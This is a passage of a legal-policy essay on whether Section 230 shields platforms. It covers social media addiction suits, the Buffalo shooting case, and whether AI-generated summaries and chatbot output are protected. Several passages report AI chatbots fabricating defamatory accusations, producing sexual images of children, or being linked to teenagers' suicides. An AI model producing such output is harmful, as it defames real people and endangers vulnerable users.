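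Meta asked the judge to throw out the Los Angeles verdict. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that the company argued the woman had been addicted to other people's posts, not to the platforms. On 9 June the judge refused a new trial and rejected the Section 230 defence, reasoning that the verdict depended on design features rather than content. Higher courts may see that distinction differently, because a feed's design would not addict anyone without the posts.

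The verdicts are a problem for Masnick's prediction that removing the protection would "only" lead to lawsuits that fail, because at least some plaintiffs who reach a jury can persuade it. But the judge upheld the Los Angeles verdict because, in her view, it was not about content, so it does not show that a claim over recommending a particular video would succeed. The cases were also against two of the world's richest companies, so they reveal little about the risk to somebody like Riley.

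### Immunity or defence: California v. Meta

Gellis's cost argument depends on Section 230 ending bad cases quickly, and in August 2026 the court that covers Silicon Valley made the law less reliable for that purpose. Thousands of suits by states, school districts and individuals accuse Meta of encouraging addictive use of Facebook and Instagram and failing to protect adolescents. The trial judge held that Section 230 barred some of the claims but let others go ahead. Meta appealed at once, and TikTok joined the appeal.

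Parties in federal court normally have to wait for the final judgment before they appeal, unless a later appeal could not correct the ruling. Immunity from suit can qualify for this exception because it is a right not to litigate at all, which would be lost if the case went to trial. A defence to liability does not qualify, because an appeals court can still reverse the judgment.

In the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), Judge Jacqueline Nguyen held for a unanimous panel that Section 230 is only a defence to liability. Meta relied on Section 230(e)(3), under which "no cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed" under inconsistent state laws. It argued that the second half would be redundant unless the first half conferred immunity from suit. Nguyen thought Congress might have wanted to cover every kind of proceeding. She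 noted that when Congress wants to grant immunity from suit it says so, as in an antitrust statute that expressly grants a right not to bear the cost of discovery and trial. The Tenth Circuit reached the same conclusion in 2016.

The panel dismissed the appeals and denied as moot Meta's emergency motion to postpone a trial. The trial was days away, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*.

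Masnick's reply, Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, cites Jeff Kosseff, who wrote a history of the law and says the negotiators in Congress added the "no cause of action" clause deliberately, to head off litigation. The Fourth Circuit has also described Section 230 as an immunity from suit, though not in a ruling on immediate appeals. In April, a Massachusetts court had read the clause the way Masnick does. Techdirt's *Section 230 Is Dying By A Thousand Workarounds* (2026) explains that he was only half pleased, because the court heard Meta's early appeal but then decided that Section 230 did not protect the company.

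Masnick has a point about the wording of the clause. "No cause of action may be brought" sounds like a bar on suing, and Nguyen's explanation is partly conjecture. But the clause covers only state and local law, and the *Gonzalez* family sued under a federal statute, so even Masnick's reading would not have given Google immunity from suit in that case.

The practical effect is also smaller than his headline suggests. A platform can still move to dismiss at the start of a case, and if the trial judge agrees, the case ends as cheaply as before. But it loses the right to appeal immediately if the judge disagrees. It can ask permission to appeal early, although the trial judge had refused Meta permission over an earlier group of claims. The ruling therefore hurts platforms most when a judge gets the law wrong or the law is unsettled, and the law on recommendations is very unsettled.

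Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cope (2026) argues against the decision in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* because of its effect on small platforms. EPIC, a privacy group, raises the opposite concern, that a party able to appeal every ruling immediately could prolong a case indefinitely and make it more expensive. Like a small platform, a family suing Meta can run out of money in a long case.

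### Foreseeability: Patterson v. Meta

In May 2022 Payton Gendron murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and victims' relatives sued many platforms, alleging that addictive design had helped to radicalise him. In March 2024 the trial court refused to dismiss the claims. The companies appealed before trial, and in July 2025 the Appellate Division, Fourth Department, reversed that decision in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). The vote was 3–2, according to Goldman's *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting*, and the majority relied on both Section 230 and the First Amendment.

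The plaintiffs' lawyers at Gupta Wessler (2026) argued before the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, that the platforms were addictive regardless of content, so the claims did not depend on a publisher's duties. The Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) proposed a middle course, in which Section 230 would protect recommendations but not harmful design decisions.

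On 23 November 2026 the court upheld the dismissal by 4–3 and largely avoided the dispute. *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (Goldman, 2026) describes an unsigned, six-paragraph majority opinion. The majority dismissed the claims against Meta, Alphabet and Reddit because the attack was not a natural and foreseeable consequence of how they had designed their platforms. Gendron's actions were "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain". The majority left the Section 230 dismissal in place for Amazon, Twitch, Discord and 4chan because the complaints had never identified those defendants' addictive features.

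Judge Caitlin Halligan cast the fourth vote. She agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged addictive design, but thought Gendron's long planning and extreme violence were too remote from it. She also noted that the plaintiffs themselves accepted that racist content was a necessary link in the causal chain. She expressed doubts about Section 230 as well. In her view, a 2011 New York precedent protecting "traditional editorial functions" does little to settle whether what modern platforms do is such a function.

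Judge Jenny Rivera wrote for the three dissenters, who would have let the claims against Meta, Alphabet and Reddit proceed. They cited Gendron's diary, in which he called himself an online "addict" (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*).

This defeat gives some support to the plaintiffs' side in the wider debate. Ordinary tort law disposed of the claims against Meta, Alphabet and Reddit before trial, as it had in *Taamneh*, without the court having to decide whether Section 230 covers recommendations. But the court was divided by a single vote, the appeals took more than two and a half years, and the claims ended before trial only because New York allowed the companies to appeal at that stage. Under the Ninth Circuit's rule, they might have had to go through discovery and a trial before appealing. A small forum in the same position could easily have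 settled or shut down.

The ruling also does not affect the addiction suits, because a footnote limits it to cases in which a platform's features harmed the attacker and not the plaintiffs directly. Halligan wrote that she had "little doubt" a plaintiff could adequately connect a platform's design to mental health harm in young users.

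## Applying the arguments to AI that selects or generates content

The *Gonzalez* brief does not discuss generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce new text or images), so applying its reasoning to chatbots means extending it. Its only AI example is in a footnote, where Gellis cites the Institute's case study of Discord, a chat service that had added AI moderation to catch abusive posts. She offers it as evidence that platforms improve when the law leaves them free to experiment. According to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a federal court in California later held in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (December 2024) that a platform does not lose Section 230's protection by moderating with AI.

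### One accusation, four systems

Suppose someone posts a false claim that a local builder stole a customer's deposit, and the builder sues the company whose software spread it. Under Gellis's test, the result depends on who made the content objectionable.

If a social network ranks a post at the top of a feed, the content still comes from the poster, so Section 230 protects the network. Gellis was writing about this situation.

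The result is the same for a search engine that quotes the post word for word. The poster may never have used the search engine, but Gellis notes that the content's creator need not be a user of the service. Quoted text can still mislead. When Colin O'Kroley searched for his own name, he found a Google snippet that ran together a child-indecency case and the title of his own unrelated lawsuit, because a legal website had listed one after the other. The Sixth Circuit held in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016) that Section 230 protected Google. Nobody had accused O'Kroley of anything, and the false impression came from how the software cut the excerpt. If "imbued" is read literally, Gellis's test would give Google less protection than the court did.

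Suppose the search engine shows an AI summary saying that the builder "was convicted of stealing a deposit". The poster made up the theft, and the software added the false claim of a conviction. Under the test, the company fairly clearly has no protection for the claim about the conviction, because nobody else supplied it.

The theft example is harder because the company's software chose the words, even though the objectionable part came from the poster, and Section 230 counts anyone who creates information even "in part" as a provider of it. Eric Schnapper, the *Gonzalez* family's lawyer, gave the Supreme Court a similar example, in which someone reads in a book that John Doe is a shoplifter and then sends an email saying so. Schnapper argued that Section 230 does not protect the sender just because somebody else said it first.

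Smaller errors are harder still to judge. If the post said "I suspect he stole it" and the summary drops "I suspect", part of the libel comes from the poster and part from the software. But an error that only gets the month wrong adds nothing to the libel.

In the last case, there is no post. A user asks a chatbot whether the builder is reliable, and it makes up the theft. The test points to the company as the creator of the accusation. It would point to the user if he had asked for a fake news story accusing the builder of theft, because then the accusation would be his. If he asks for the worst thing the builder has ever done, he invites an accusation without supplying one. Gellis argues that a platform does not create contentious content merely by attracting it. By the same reasoning, the user would not create the accusation merely by inviting it, so the company would still be the creator.

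### Gorsuch and the law's authors

Justice Neil Gorsuch raised the distinction between selecting and generating content at the *Gonzalez* argument in February 2023. Lawfare quotes him as saying that AI "generates poetry" and polemics, that this goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", and that it is not protected. He was stating a premise for a question about recommendations, and his next words were "Let's assume that's right". The Washington Examiner's *AI chatbots aren’t protected by Section 230, Gorsuch says* presented the premise as his view of the law.

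Gorsuch returned to the point with Malcolm Stewart, who was arguing for the government. He summarized the government's argument and asked Stewart whether the summary was fair. In that summary, a platform keeps its protection when it picks or digests other people's content, whether or not its tools are neutral, but has no protection for content generated beyond those functions, even if a neutral rule generates it. He gave artificial intelligence as an example.

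Gorsuch took his verbs from the statute's definition of the software suppliers it covers. The word "digest" could matter a good deal for AI summaries, because a company could argue from it that Congress expected services to condense what others had written. Stewart's reply weakens that argument. He said a service that performs these functions still qualifies for protection, but only from liability for third-party content. On that view, a search engine that digests the post about the builder could still be liable for adding the conviction.

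Ron Wyden, now a senator, and Christopher Cox, who wrote Section 230, supported Google in *Gonzalez* but took the opposite side on chatbots. In *The authors of Section 230*, Wyden and Cox (2023) wrote that the law does not protect anyone who creates content even in part, and that applications such as ChatGPT "by definition, create content". Gizmodo's *Section 230 Doesn’t Cover Elon Musk’s Ass* says Wyden repeated the point in early 2026 about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after reports that it was producing sexual images of children.

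Courts give little weight to what legislators say about a statute decades after passing it. "By definition" also overstates the point, because a chatbot can repeat a user's own words. But Wyden and Cox are being consistent, because someone can accept everything Gellis says about recommendations and still think that chatbots fall outside the law.

### The case for protecting chatbots

The fullest argument on the other side appeared in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). Its author, Jess Miers, was then a lawyer at the Chamber of Progress, the industry group. She was answering Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar who had argued in Lawfare that courts would probably exclude language models. (Perault was not pleased by the prospect. He expected companies to restrict their products sharply if every prompt could lead to a lawsuit.)

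Miers argued that ChatGPT produces nothing until a user prompts it, and that its answers consist of information other people put on the web. She compared it to a search engine and to the open comments box in *Roommates.com*. Besides *O'Kroley*, she relied on *Obado v. Magedson*, in which a court protected a search engine's automatic suggestions linking a man's name to unflattering terms. The court reasoned that the suggestions only showed that other websites and users had made the connection.

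That reasoning doesn't cover the invented theft. Section 230 applies to information that someone else "provided". The model learned from its training text how people write about theft, but no website or user had connected the builder with stealing, so nobody else provided the accusation. In a reply to a reader under the article, Miers herself said the better argument was that the user creates the content by writing the prompt. She wrote "who knows" about an AI acting without any human prompting.

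Masnick found her convincing. In Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill*, he criticised a 2023 Senate bill that would have excluded generative AI from Section 230. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. He asked how anyone could distinguish a search snippet from a chatbot's answer, since both respond to a query using a large body of other people's writing. He would hold whoever wrote the prompt or published the result responsible.

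This works well for a user who knowingly spreads a chatbot's falsehood, but badly for an AI summary that a search engine shows to everyone who looks up the builder, because none of those people asked for an accusation or published one. Masnick also argued that the company would probably win because it did not know the statement was false, but only after expensive litigation. His later argument that a recommendation is an opinion does not help here, because "He stole a deposit" is a statement of fact.

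Miers and Masnick were giving their own opinions in articles published after the *Gonzalez* brief, which does not commit the Institute to either.

### AI output in court

The most direct rulings concern advertising. On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court for Northern California decided two suits over Facebook ads for Chinese penny stocks. The ads were part of pump-and-dump frauds, in which criminals talk up a cheap stock and then sell their own shares. Meta invoked Section 230 in both cases.

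Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, compares the two decisions. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the complaint was that Facebook's algorithms had amplified the ads, and Seeborg held that Section 230 barred it because the scammers alone had chosen the false content. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false statements. If a scammer told the tool to promise enormous weekly returns, it would produce a batch of ads with new text and images. Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have generated the language without the scammers, but held that the language was "still the creation of Meta".

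Seeborg therefore distinguished selecting content from generating it in two rulings on the same day, both about the same kind of fraud. His ruling in *Bouck* also directly answers Miers's argument about prompts, but the answer is preliminary because, as Baran, Kim and Halberstadter point out, he had to assume that the allegations were true. In June he dismissed *Bouck* anyway, because a 1998 statute bars certain securities claims under state law. The plaintiffs had avoided Section 230 by alleging that the false statements were partly Meta's, but that allegation made their case a securities suit. Another judge followed him in two similar cases in July, so an appeals court may never review the March ruling.

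Seeborg was also unpersuaded by Meta's claim that it could not have noticed the fraud because software reviewed the ads. He said Meta had chosen to use the software. Goldman complains that he skipped the difficult question of when a machine "knows" something. Gellis's brief, however, describes algorithms much as Seeborg did, as tools that people choose to use. A platform can use that description to defend its rankings, but it would weaken a company's argument that it isn't responsible for what its chatbot wrote.

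Most suits over chatbots have not involved Section 230. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, Walters, a radio host, sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It held that a reader in the journalist's position could not reasonably have taken the output as fact, and that Walters had shown neither fault nor recoverable damages. OpenAI had not based its motion to dismiss on Section 230, and the statute played no part in the result. The case lasted almost two years and went through discovery, roughly as Masnick had predicted for such a claim.

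A similar suit by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is at an early stage. He alleges that Google's Bard chatbot spread false accusations of sexual assault against him. On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court let the suit proceed, relying on ordinary defamation precedents. Claims Journal (2026) mentions no Section 230 defence in its report of the decision. Starbuck also claims, based on the chatbot's output, that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model. Adams called this theory sensational but would not reject it before discovery, so a company may have to go through discovery even if it expects to win because it lacked knowledge.

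In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of Character.AI over the suicide of her teenage son, who had become attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. The company relied on the First Amendment, not Section 230. One observer told Fortune (2025) that this was "kind of a recognition" that a Section 230 defence would probably fail for chatbots. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, including product liability and wrongful death. According to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. The case has reportedly settled, so no higher court will rule on that question in this case. If other judges agree with her, chatbot companies will have trouble using the First Amendment defence that Masnick treats as the fallback when Section 230 is gone.

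OpenAI invoked Section 230 in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, who was 16, took his own life after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months, and his parents sued. Lawler (2025) reported in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* that the company's November 2025 response called his use of the product improper and argued that Section 230 blocked the claims. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The Section 230 argument appears to be untested so far. Gellis's test would not help OpenAI much, because the parents are suing over ChatGPT's replies, which their son did not write.

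No court seems to have ruled on liability for AI summaries. In August 2026, Crowell & Moring still described the issue as a question of first impression.

### Liability and safer design

Jonathan Stray designs recommender systems at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an AI safety research group at Berkeley. He and five other technologists joined a *Gonzalez* brief by the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology (2023). The brief supported Google with much the same argument as the *Force* majority, adding that there is no technical difference between displaying a post and recommending it. It also warned that liability for recommendations would discourage new ranking algorithms and push platforms to delete doubtful posts instead of showing them to fewer people.

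CHAI's *Brief of Center for Democracy and Technology and 6 Technologies* explains why a group worried about the harms of recommender systems took Google's side. It argues that a legal distinction based on the type of algorithm would discourage the safer algorithms that CHAI wants people to build. This is a good objection to rules about personalisation as such, because software that detects a teenager's distress and shows her fewer videos about self-harm is just as personalised as software that shows her more.

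CHAI adds that platforms' liability should depend on whether they contributed to harmful effects. This is hard to reconcile with the brief, which asked the Court to bar claims over ranking even where the ranking contributed to the harm. Under the brief's approach, plaintiffs could still sue over content that the platform helped to create, or under other areas of law such as privacy and antitrust.

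The opposing argument is that legal protection weakens companies' incentive to prevent harm. According to ArcaMax, Senator Brian Schatz said at a Senate hearing in March 2026 that fixing known harms would cost platforms money, and asked why they would bother while federal law protected them. Public Knowledge's *Sorry Sydney* likewise argues that shielding chatbot companies from liability would leave society to bear the consequences of barely tested technology while the companies kept the profits.

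Neither side offers measurements, but they disagree less than it seems. A rule that made companies pay for harm, whatever algorithm they used, would answer CHAI's objection and create the incentive Schatz wants. It would not answer Gellis's objection, which is about the cost of being sued at all.

Miers argued that losing Section 230 could lead chatbot companies to drop their safeguards. This seems wrong. After *Stratton Oakmont*, a service faced less legal risk if it left its users' posts alone, but a company that is liable for its own chatbot's output gains nothing by leaving it unfiltered.

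The risk is greater if courts protect only neutral chatbots. Crowell & Moring already advises companies that want to keep Section 230 protection to avoid prompts and default settings that steer output based on its content. The firm also tells them to document their guardrails against made-up answers, so it is not telling them to abandon safety. But a default that keeps a chatbot from discussing suicide methods with a teenager also steers output based on its content.
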